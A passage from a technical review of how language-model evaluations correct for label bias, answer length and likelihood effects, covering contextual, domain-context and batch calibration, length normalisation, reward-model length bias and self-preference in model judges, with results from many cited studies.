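Zhao and colleagues tried several placeholders, and all of them improved on the raw score, but by different amounts, which suggests that placeholders have some content of their own. On SST-2 with one example, calibrating on the word "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, "N/A" raised it to 74.2% and a string of random letters raised it to 79.3%. The string "abc" did better than "N/A" on SST-2 and worse on AG News, so an evaluator would need labelled data to know which to choose.

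Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that calibrating GPT-J, an open model, on "N/A" made it slightly favour the positive label on each of three collections of reviews. A longer run of "N/A"s strengthened the effect, but random English words did not produce it. A likely explanation is that "N/A" sounds faintly negative, so the model gives the negative label extra probability after it. Dividing by that inflated probability would then lower the negative label's score on real reviews.

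Empty inputs cause a further problem in entailment tests, where a model reads two texts and decides whether one follows from the other. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) points out that the placeholder has to fill both slots. "N/A" appears to entail "N/A" because the strings are identical, so the baseline includes a reasonable judgement about the pair as well as any prior preference for a label.

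They tested this on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smaller of two Google models, from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above chance. It raised the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L from 64.7% to 69.7%. The explanation may be incomplete, because dividing by an inflated baseline for "entailment" should push predictions away from that label, but Zhou and colleagues appear to describe the calibrated predictions as leaning towards it.

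More recent results are just as mixed. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found that contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B by 8.7 and 11.7 points on two entailment tests, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on four groups of MMLU questions with lettered options. On the MMLU questions, calibration introduced a strong letter preference. The model's bias rose from between 0.04 and 0.15 to between 0.34 and 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that it chose each letter exactly as often as that letter was correct. The instruction-tuned version of the model lost no more than 1.7 points of accuracy.

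### Random words from the task's own texts

Some label biases appear only when the input contains words from the task's own texts. GPT-J showed no preference when Fei and colleagues asked it to label random English words as "hate" or "neutral". When they instead drew the random words from a dataset of tweets used to test hate speech detection, the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95. They call this domain-label bias. A placeholder like "N/A" cannot reveal it because the placeholder contains none of the words that cause it.

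Their repair, domain-context calibration, uses that vocabulary for the baseline. The evaluator pools the words of the unlabelled test items and draws M random texts from the pool, each as long as an average item. The baseline is the average label probability over these texts:

P̄(y | C) = (1/M) × [P(y | random text 1, C) + … + P(y | random text M, C)]

The evaluator then divides by this baseline as before. Fei and colleagues used 20 random texts. The next table gives the average macro-F1 on three Twitter tests, for hate, irony and offensive language. Macro-F1 combines missed items and false alarms into a score for each label, then averages those scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

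| Model and number of examples | Raw | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

The researchers chose these tests because their domain-label bias is large, so the gains are near the upper end of the range. Adding more examples did not remove the bias. With sixteen examples, the raw scores were 53.7 for GPT-J and 48.0 for GPT-3, slightly higher than with eight but still lower than with none.

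Replacing the labels in the hate speech test with "X" and "Y", which have no connection with the subject, removed the domain-label bias and improved raw accuracy. But keeping "hate" and "neutral" and applying domain-context calibration gave the best result. The association between "hate" and hostile vocabulary causes the bias, but it also helps the model tell the tweets apart.

Random words don't solve the problem with entailment tests, because they still have to fill both slots. With domain-context calibration, PaLM 2-S scored 65.6% on QNLI, well below its score without calibration. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental relations between the two random strings.

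### Averaging over real inputs

Batch calibration does without invented inputs. The evaluator scores a batch of M real items, averages each label's log-probability over the batch, and subtracts that average from the label's score on every item:

baseline(y) = (1/M) × [log P(y | x₁, C) + … + log P(y | x_M, C)]

score(y) = log P(y | x, C) − baseline(y)

The items have to be scored anyway, so this requires no further runs of the model, and about ten unlabelled items are enough for a usable average. On QNLI, it gave PaLM 2-S an accuracy of 82.5% and PaLM 2-L 87.9%. Over 13 tests with one worked example per label, Zhou and colleagues report these averages:

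| Model | Raw | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

The method's weakness is that a batch average reflects the true mix of labels as well as the model's bias. Suppose a model with no bias toward either label gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 for clearly positive reviews, 0.6 for mildly positive ones and 0.1 for negative ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies every review correctly. To keep the arithmetic short, this table uses the average probability as the baseline, which becomes the new cutoff. Averaging log-probabilities gives the same accuracies.

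| Batch of 100 | Clearly positive | Mildly positive | Negative | New cutoff | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mostly positive | 54 | 36 | 10 | 0.71 | 64% |

In the second batch, the model often predicts "Positive" because most of the reviews are positive. The correction treats this as bias and relabels all 36 mildly positive reviews as negative. A larger batch would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

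This may explain some of the cases where batch calibration did worse than the raw score. With PaLM 2-L, it lost about 3 points on each of two paraphrase tests, MRPC and QQP. Roughly two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases. With no worked examples, it lowered PaLM 2-S from 85.7% to 67.9% on CB, which has few items labeled "neutral". The correction can still help when labels are imbalanced. With one example per label, it raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on CB from 45.7% to 78.2%, presumably because the examples had caused a bias larger than the error from the imbalance.

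Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the baseline by a weight fitted to labelled items, which raised PaLM 2-S's average by 1 point and its score on CB by 8.9. Similarly, in *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a Nokia system that chooses among fixed options and subtracts only three quarters of a batch baseline. They warn that the method assumes the labels are not extremely imbalanced. The correction helped on their 20-option tests, but on a separate set of 46,320 decisions it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% with one model and from 67.6% to 65.6% with another.

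*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes a related method, acknowledges that equal numbers of each label are unrealistic in general. It adds that the true proportions are hard to estimate from a few labelled examples and an unlabelled test set.

An evaluator who has labels can avoid the problem by averaging over a balanced sample. Bhatt and Ivanova do this with about 100 questions. On a reading test with yes-or-no answers, their method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 85.5% for batch calibration and 70.8% for contextual calibration. All their tests were balanced, so they could not measure how much a balanced sample helps on an unbalanced test.

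### How much of the lean a placeholder captures

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) compared these corrections on an extreme form of label bias, in which a model gives nearly every item the same label. They tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, three of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When the two labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost every time, even when the eight worked examples were split evenly between them. On a balanced test, such a model scores about 50%, the same as random guessing.

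Of 45 combinations of model and label pair that had collapsed in this way, contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each restored a reasonable balance in 16. Batch calibration did so in all 45, largely because subtracting the average centres the scores on zero, which tends to leave about half the items on either side. It also restored accuracy in 36 of the 45, a more informative result than the balance. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the items once the lean was gone. The test items were balanced, which is the best case for a batch average.

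To see why placeholders so often failed, Guo and Yuan divided the lean after a placeholder by the average lean on real items. In the 38 worst cases, contextual calibration never worked when this ratio was below 0.55 (18 cases), and it worked in four of the five cases where the ratio was at least 0.8. The placeholder lean was always in the same direction as the real one but often smaller, so subtracting it removed only part of the bias. For one model, the correction succeeded with up to 16 worked examples but failed with 24, because the lean on real reviews had grown more than the lean on placeholders.

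Word frequency did not reliably predict which label the models collapsed onto either. When one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the models collapsed onto the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. This is some evidence against common token bias as a general explanation.

A model also doesn't have a single prior that an evaluator could measure once and reuse. Bhatt and Ivanova took corrections computed in one setting and applied them in another, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10.4% of transfers to another model of the same family succeeded, as did 10.4% of those to another prompt format and 21.9% of those to another test of the same type.

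### Labels of more than one token

Early calibration methods mostly assumed that each label is a single token. For longer labels, they calibrated only the first token, which fails when labels share that token. For example, "very positive" and "very negative" would get identical scores because both begin with "very". The first token can also begin words that are not labels. In a test of question types, "Ab" might begin the label "Abbreviation", but it might also begin "Ability" or "About".

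Scoring the whole label creates what *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) calls label length bias. Multiplying the token probabilities favours short labels such as "Sports", while averaging over tokens favours labels whose endings are easy to predict. "Business & Finance" benefits from averaging because "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &".

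Dividing by a placeholder baseline doesn't fix this on its own. The researchers illustrate the problem by adding an absurd label, the long opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities*, to a sentiment test. The input was a glowing product review whose correct label was "very positive". Llama 3.1 8B gave the Dickens label a raw probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. But the label's baseline probability was far lower, so the ratio between the two was enormous, and contextual calibration gave the label a corrected probability of 0.99.

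Normalised contextual calibration adjusts for length before dividing. For a label of n tokens, it takes the nth root of the label's probability, both after the real item and after the placeholders, and divides the one by the other. With a single placeholder, the logarithm of this score is

(1/n) × [log P(y | x, C) − log P(y | placeholder, C)]

This is the label's PMI averaged over its tokens. In the Dickens example, averaging spreads the huge ratio over about 70 tokens. The sentence's corrected probability falls to 0.04, and "very positive" ranks first with 0.81.

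Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested the method on eight classification tests with multi-token labels, using five worked examples. For each of five models, average macro-F1 was 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than with the next-best method. The largest gains came on tests with many labels. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on 20 Newsgroups rose from 43.3 to 67.7. The method also works for multiple-choice questions in the cloze layout, where it raised the same model's average on three tests from 47.2 to 51.9.

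It did worse than the uncorrected scores on AG News and SST-5, a review test with five grades. The researchers suggest that the five examples had already shown the model nearly every label, so there was little bias left to correct. Their own comparison of baselines on Llama 3.1 8B suggests another cause. The figures are macro-F1:

| Baseline | Eight tests, whole label, no length adjustment | Eight tests, length-normalised | AG News, length-normalised | SST-5, length-normalised |
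|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 54.7 | 85.3 | 38.6 |
| Placeholders | 15.4 | 63.5 | 78.0 | 38.2 |
| Random words from the task | 17.7 | 65.6 | 83.8 | 44.2 |
| Batch average | 22.2 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 49.5 |

Without the length adjustment, every baseline made the average far worse, so for long labels the adjustment matters more than the choice of baseline. But on AG News and SST-5, replacing the placeholders with real or random text from the task removes most of the damage. If these tests had needed no correction, the other baselines should have done harm too. Macro-F1 may somewhat overstate how well the batch average works, since it rewards spreading predictions over all the labels. The batch average could look worse when measured by accuracy on a test with very unequal label frequencies.

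## How should answer length be corrected?

Correcting for length takes less computation than subtracting a prior. The program already has each option's log-likelihood and only has to divide it by the option's length, whereas PMI requires another run of the model. By 2021, as Holtzman and colleagues noted, this division had become standard because it gave better results than the raw score. Length can still affect the score even when accuracy improves, and recent work finds that the division often replaces a bias towards short answers with one towards long answers.

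### Counting tokens or bytes

Three rules are in common use. For an answer y of m tokens and b bytes, they are

raw score = log P(y | x)

per-token score = log P(y | x) / m

per-byte score = log P(y | x) / b

Plain English letters and spaces take one byte each, so per-byte and per-character scores are the same for most English tests.

The rules can pick three different answers to one question, such as why steel bridges have small gaps between their sections. The log-likelihoods below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

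| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Raw | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to save money | 3 | 13 | **−6.3** | −2.10 | −0.48 |
| to let the rain run off the road | 8 | 32 | −10.4 | **−1.30** | −0.33 |
| because temperature changes cause expansion | 5 | 43 | −9.0 | −1.80 | **−0.21** |

The raw score picks the shortest option. The per-token score picks the option with the most words, most of them easy to predict. Only the per-byte score picks the right answer, because that answer happens to use long words. If the test writer had worded it as "so it has room to grow when it is hot", with a log-likelihood of −13.5, the rain option would have beaten it under all three rules.

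Per-token scores also depend on the tokeniser. Suppose a second model gives all three options the same probabilities as the first, but its tokeniser splits "temperature" and "expansion" into two tokens each. The right answer then has seven tokens and a per-token score of −1.29, so it now narrowly beats the rain answer. For this reason, EleutherAI's evaluation harness reports raw and per-byte results for multiple-choice tests, but not per-token results.

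Some papers report both raw and length-corrected results instead of choosing one. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which proposes a new model design, gives both raw and per-token accuracy on ARC-Easy because the answer options differ in length. But when two models are compared this way, a different one may score higher on each measure. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares raw, length-averaged and prior-corrected scores and finds that the models' predictions change with the scoring rule.

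Qian and colleagues found that dividing the score by the answer's length in characters worked slightly better on their small models than the raw score or PMI, winning 55% of comparisons. Most of the advantage came from the criterion of how well scores are separated from chance. None of their criteria measures whether long and short answers are treated alike, so the result isn't evidence that dividing by characters removes length bias.

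### Length as a rough prior

Dividing by length is closely related to correcting for the answer's prior. Suppose that, without the question, every token of every answer has the same log-probability, −h. The prior of an answer with m tokens is then

log P(y) = −hm

ANPMI then ranks the options exactly as the per-token score does, while PMI becomes

log P(y | x) + hm

This adds a fixed credit for each token. Both are prior corrections in which the baseline depends only on length.

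A token count is exact, unlike a measured prior, but it measures only an answer's length. "Whirlpool bath" and "coffee cup" are both two words long, so correcting for word count cannot change which one scores higher, however much they differ in frequency.

### Why division often goes too far

*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) analyses when raw and length-normalised scores are appropriate and shows that the bias of each depends on how answer lengths are distributed. In its experiments, normalisation often over-corrected and favoured longer answers. Kumar's CommonsenseQA results showed the same over-correction.

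A simple model shows how the reversal can come about. It is an illustration, not Oostermeijer's derivation. The first words of an answer are often the hardest to predict, because they settle what the answer is about, and many later words follow from them. Suppose that every answer loses 6 at the start and another 0.5 for each token:

log P(y | x) = −6 − 0.5m

The next table compares three equally good answers under this assumption.

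| Tokens | Raw | Per token | Raw, with 0.5 added back per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.0 | −3.5 | −6.0 |
| 5 | −8.5 | −1.7 | −6.0 |
| 20 | −16.0 | −0.8 | −6.0 |

The raw score favours the shortest answer, and the per-token score favours the longest because it spreads the initial loss of 6 over more tokens. Dividing by length would be right if there were no initial loss, since every answer would then average −0.5 per token, while the raw score would be right if later tokens added no loss.

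The size of the error depends on the answers' lengths. Going from two tokens to five raises the per-token score by 1.8, but going from 20 to 23 raises it by only 0.04. Dividing by length is therefore riskier on a test with one-word and five-word options than on one where every option is a full sentence. If all the options have the same length, the raw and per-token scores rank them identically. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how their own weights have been compressed, avoids the problem by using options, such as "16-bit", that all have the same number of tokens.

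The initial loss is an extreme case when the scored text begins with the option's letter. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, has four prompts whose answers are a letter followed by the option's full text. Suppose a prompt also lists the options, so that after writing the letter a model only has to copy the rest. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, and copying adds no loss, the log-likelihoods are −0.51 and −1.61. If option A has 20 bytes and option B has 80, the per-byte scores are −0.026 and −0.020, so dividing by length reverses a clear preference for A because B is longer.

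Oostermeijer proposes a replacement called Bayesian accuracy, which computes the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length. The general form follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that an option is the right one is proportional to the probability of its text multiplied by a prior weight, and the evaluator can let that weight depend on length:

P(y is right | x, options) ∝ P(y | x) × w(m)

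If w(m) grows as e^(λm), the logarithm of the right-hand side is log P(y | x) + λm. The last column of the table shows this score for λ = 0.5. Because the correction adds λm instead of dividing by length, it removes the part of the score that falls linearly with length and leaves the initial loss unchanged.

Bayesian accuracy needs no extra model runs. It consistently had less length bias than either of the usual rules across several benchmarks and with different numbers of worked examples. However, it targets linear effects of length. If an answer's later tokens are progressively easier to predict, the loss does not grow linearly, and a fixed credit per token will give the longest answers too much.

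The simple version also requires a value for λ. An evaluator could estimate it without an answer key by fitting a line to log-likelihood against length for all the options in a test. This works if right and wrong options have similar lengths. If the right answers tend to be longer, their higher scores make the line too flat and the correction too weak.

Test writers often make the right answer longer because they add qualifications to keep it strictly true. A length-neutral score removes this clue, just as PMI removes the effect of an answer's overall probability. If the goal is to measure knowledge of the subject, removing the clue improves the measurement even if accuracy falls.

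### Models that prefer longer options

The cloze layout penalizes long answers because it adds up log-probabilities. If a model instead reads all the options in the prompt and chooses one, its choice doesn't depend on that sum, and it can be biased toward long answers.

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested models that take both images and text. Each of their 5,976 questions has an image of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish and four descriptions, from which the model must pick the one that fits. GPT-4o wrote four versions of each question. In the first, all the options are long, and in the second, all are about half that length. In the third, the right answer is short and the wrong ones are long, and the fourth is the reverse. The table gives accuracy in percent on the bird questions,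 using options that describe the bird without naming its species.

| Model | All long | All short | Right answer shorter | Right answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

Naming the species narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With the species named, GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.3% when the right answer was shorter and 95.8% when it was longer.

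Part of this may be sound judgement. A long description of the right bird offers more features to confirm, and the short wrong ones may be too vague to rule out. The models did better when all the options were long than when all were short, which suggests that the extra detail is useful. But long wrong descriptions should be easier to reject, because they contain more features that the picture contradicts, and the models often chose them anyway. When the researchers blurred the bird pictures, the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with all-long options fell from 64.9% to 35.7%. The gap between its results with longer and shorter right answers widened from 66.8 to 72 points. This fits the researchers' view that the model relies on length when the picture is less informative.

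They then tried PMI, with a prior measured without the image, and division by the number of tokens. The results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Questions and score | Right answer shorter | Right answer longer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds without names, uncorrected | 26.6 | 93.4 | 60.0 |
| Birds without names, PMI | 46.5 | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| Birds without names, per token | 41.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Dogs with breed names, uncorrected | 58.8 | 93.3 | 76.1 |
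| Dogs with breed names, PMI | 69.7 | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| Dogs with breed names, per token | 67.0 | 86.7 | 76.9 |

Both corrections raised accuracy when the right answer was shorter and lowered it when the right answer was longer. Atabuzzaman and colleagues count this as a failure because the average hardly improved. The corrections look better as a treatment for length bias, since PMI reduced the accuracy gap on the bird questions from 66.8 points to 28, though it didn't make the model better at recognising birds. The average also gives equal weight to the two kinds of question, which may not be equally common in a given test. Either correction would lower the score on a test where the right answer is usually the longest and raise it where the right answer is usually the shortest.

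The direction of the per-token result is puzzling. A log-probability is negative, so dividing it by a larger token count brings it closer to zero, which should help long options. The opposite happened, so the result must depend on some detail of how the researchers computed the option scores, and another program that applies the same formula may not reproduce it.

Dividing an answer's score by its length usually raises long answers relative to short ones. This helps in the cloze layout, where the summed score penalises long answers, but is harmful wherever a model already favours them. An evaluator who switches layouts and keeps the old correction may therefore add to the bias. Evaluators with an answer key can check for this by comparing accuracy on questions where the right answer is the longest option with accuracy on questions where it is the shortest, before and after the correction.

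Another of the study's experiments shows that a correction of fixed sign can fail badly. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the preference for long options appears only about halfway through the network. The researchers therefore took option probabilities from earlier layers and used the early answer whenever it differed from the final one in a way related to length. On the bird questions without names, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% when the right answer was shorter but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% when it was longer. A second version scored 48.4% and 95.0%, but it used advance information about whether the right answer was shorter or longer, which no evaluator has for a new question.

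### When the yardstick has the same bias

Free-text answers can't be marked against a key as multiple-choice answers can, so researchers often check a score against an automatic measure of correctness, which length can also affect. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, study scores meant to show when a model's answer is likely to be wrong, such as the probability the model assigns to the answer. They prove that length bias in both a score and the correctness measure systematically distorts the ranking of scores.

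*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises the evidence for this argument. Counting an answer's tokens was competitive with uncertainty scores when correctness was measured by similarity to a reference text, as with ROUGE-L, which counts shared words. When the correctness measure was unaffected by length, the token count ranked last. The rank correlation with length had a magnitude of 0.9 for sequence probability and 0.7 for perplexity, which averages per token, so much of the relationship remained after averaging.

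The paper grades by exact match, comparing a number or an option letter with the key, which removes the shared bias in most cases. But an answer that the grading program cannot parse counts as wrong, so if long answers fail to parse more often, length affects the grades again.

### Translation scores and accumulated errors

Some automatic scorers are sensitive to length even though they don't add up log-probabilities. Quality estimation metrics grade a translation by comparing it with the source text, without a reference translation. Some are models trained on human ratings, and others are models prompted to list errors. The human ratings are usually based on the total points deducted for errors, so a long translation tends to lose more points than a short one of the same quality, much as a long answer accumulates negative log-probabilities.

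In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six such metrics on professionally revised translations that they treat as free of errors. They scored the first segment of a document (one or two sentences), then the first two together, and so on up to five. With no errors to add up, the score should have stayed about the same, but all six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores in all ten languages. MetricX-24, a trained metric, lowered them by 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale, the equivalent of one or two minor errors at 4 points each.

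A small drop would be fair if even the revised translations contain occasional errors, because a longer passage has more chances to include one. The researchers consider the drops too large to be explained this way, especially the drop of up to 13.5 points in one model judge's scores.

Their second experiment varied the wording but not the content. They had a model rephrase each translation several times and kept 1,759 pairs of versions that differed in length but that two professional annotators both judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric should score the shorter version higher in half of the pairs.

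| Metric | Shorter preferred, from English (%) | Shorter preferred, into English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| CometKiwi (trained) | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 40.6 | 42.2 |

The two small open judges lowered their scores as correct text accumulated, but they were nearly neutral between a short and a long wording of the same content. A single adjustment for word count that removed the first effect would make them prefer wordy translations. The adjustment has to distinguish text that is longer because it covers more from text that uses more words for the same content.

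Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX-24's penalty on long passages to its training data, in which long translations rarely have a perfect score. Larger versions of the metric were no less biased in the paraphrase test. The researchers then trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its prediction by the length. Its scores fell less than the original's as passages grew beyond three segments, and its agreement with human ratings on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original's.

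This method also divides by length, but it does so during training and reverses the division afterwards. The final score still counts total errors, so a long translation with many mistakes loses more points than a short one with few. Whether it should count the total depends on the purpose. A publisher who pays for corrections cares about the total, while someone comparing two translation systems on documents of different lengths would want the error rate.

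### Reward models that learned to penalise length

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer, trained on human preferences to give each response a single number. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots, so a reward model that favours long responses can teach a chatbot to ramble. (Length enters the implicit reward by a different route, as a sum of log ratios over tokens.)

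In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems. Each problem had three solutions: a concise correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one of about the same length, and a wordy correct one (477 words on average). They measured how often each model gave each correct solution a higher reward than the wrong one. If length alone doesn't affect the reward, the wordy solution should beat the wrong one as often as the concise solution does.

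The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance with concise solutions but usually preferred the wordy correct solution to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the model. Before computing the reward, the model represents a response as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over wordy correct solutions and over concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to a standard size to get a direction p. They then removed from every response the part of h that lies along this direction:

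h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward is computed from h′ as before. Removing the direction weakens the effect of length whether the model scores longer answers higher or lower, so there is no need to know which it does, as there would be with a fixed penalty on words. This narrowed the gaps in both the old model and the newer ones.

On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and response length dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The mathematics problems showed that this model already penalised long responses, but someone who saw only the 0.27 might have concluded that it favoured them and added a length penalty. The correlation may have been positive because the longer responses in RewardBench 2 were better.

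With the correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of more than 5 points, but they chose that margin to match the spread among the top-ranked models, so a smaller loss could still matter in practice. In a more direct test, the reward models selected the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, and the correction raised the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%.

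Length is unusually easy to separate from quality in mathematics, since a solution can be padded without becoming wrong. Fein and colleagues ask only that wordiness not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. They allow the wordy and concise versions of a solution to receive different rewards, and many readers would reasonably prefer the concise one.

In open-ended writing, length and content are harder to separate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) use regression to estimate how much a response's length affects a model judge's preferences and to remove that effect from a chatbot's win rate. But in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu et al. (2025) find that length influences such judgements through the amount of information a response contains. A regression on length therefore removes credit for extra information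 even when it is useful. Hu et al. instead compare responses whose lengths fall within the same range, so that neither benefits from being much longer. This still leaves out how much a chatbot writes, which is part of what its users experience.

Sometimes the user determines the right length by asking for it. Cai et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train reward models to follow length instructions and report both less length bias and better compliance. A scorer that ignored length entirely could not do this, because it would not penalize the length of a 300-word reply to a request for 50 words.

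## Do model judges favour text they find likely?

A model judge reads a text and returns a verdict instead of adding up the text's log-probabilities, so the arithmetic that penalises long or unusually worded answers has no direct effect on the grade. The text's likelihood can still influence the verdict indirectly, because the network that produces the verdict also computes how probable each word is as it reads, and it can use that information.

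A model judge could grade probable text higher for several reasons. Well-written text may be more predictable than clumsy text, so the judge may treat predictability as a sign of quality. Improbable text may come from subjects the judge handles poorly. Or the judge may be unbiased, and good answers may tend to be more probable. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

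### Comparing a judge's errors with likelihood

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, use human grades for this purpose. They define likelihood bias as a tendency to overrate probable text and underrate improbable text, compared with people. For each text they calculate

likelihood score = log P(text | input, task description)

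unfairness score = judge's grade − human grade

They first adjust the two sets of grades to have the same mean and range. The bias score is the rank correlation between the likelihood score and the unfairness score across a dataset. It is 1 if the judge's overrating rises steadily with likelihood and 0 if the two are unrelated.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on two tasks whose outputs people had graded on separate criteria. In data-to-text, a system turns a list of facts into English sentences, and in grammar correction, it repairs a faulty sentence. The table gives the bias scores before and after the researchers applied their remedy.

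| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text: relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data-to-text: data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Data-to-text: correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Data-to-text: text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Data-to-text: fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
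| Data-to-text: overall | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Grammar correction: grammar | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction: fluency | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Grammar correction: overall | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Every bias score was positive before the remedy. In data-to-text, the bias was strongest for relevance and data coverage, which depend on the facts supplied, and generally weaker for fluency and text structure, where likelihood is closer to what people are grading. Subtracting a multiple of the log-likelihood from every grade would therefore risk removing signal from the fluency grades.

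The likelihood score is a sum over tokens, so it also falls with length. A judge that marks long outputs more harshly than people do would get a positive bias score even if wording didn't affect its marks. GPT-3.5's bias scores are even harder to interpret because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5 nevertheless had the higher bias score on every criterion. Its errors may follow some property, such as length or plain wording, that leads many models to assign text a high probability.

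To correct this bias, Ohi and colleagues put both scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and added them for each text in a training set. The sum is far from zero when a judge has overrated a probable text or underrated an improbable one. They put the eight most extreme cases in the prompt as examples, with human grades in place of the judge's. The "before" figures come from prompts with eight random examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the change.

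The remedy nearly eliminated Llama 2's overall bias on data-to-text but left most of GPT-3.5's. A lower bias score doesn't by itself show that a judge is grading better, because random errors in its grades can also reduce the score. On data-to-text, however, the judges' overall correlation with human grades also rose, from 0.48 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.40 to 0.46 for Llama 2. The grammar results moved in the same direction, but none of those changes was significant at the 5% level.

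The judge made large errors on the extreme cases, and examples of large errors might help regardless of their likelihood. Comparing them with examples chosen only for the size of the error would show whether likelihood matters to the remedy.

### Self-preference and perplexity

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Likelihood bias could explain it, since a model usually gives its own text a high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) argue for this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using perplexity, a per-token measure of how unexpected a text is to a model.

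"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" first measures self-preference in eight model judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people compared responses from two chatbots. The measure is the judge's rate of agreement with people who preferred its response, minus its rate of agreement with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 had the largest difference, 0.52, agreeing with 94.5% of the first group and 42.5% of the second.

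Mistakes in people's votes could produce a difference this large even if the judge were unbiased. Suppose GPT-4's response really was better in 95% of pairs, and people picked the worse response 8% of the time (invented figures). People would then vote against GPT-4 in 12.2% of pairs, close to the actual 12.4%. A perfect judge would agree with only 38% of those votes, because the rest would be mistakes, and would get a bias score of 0.62.

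To test the perplexity explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity to the judge. In each group, they compared how often the judge preferred a response with how often people did. Four of the six judges in this analysis responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. For those four, the relationship between perplexity and preference looked similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own response. The researchers conclude that the judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it, and that they prefer their own text because it is familiar.

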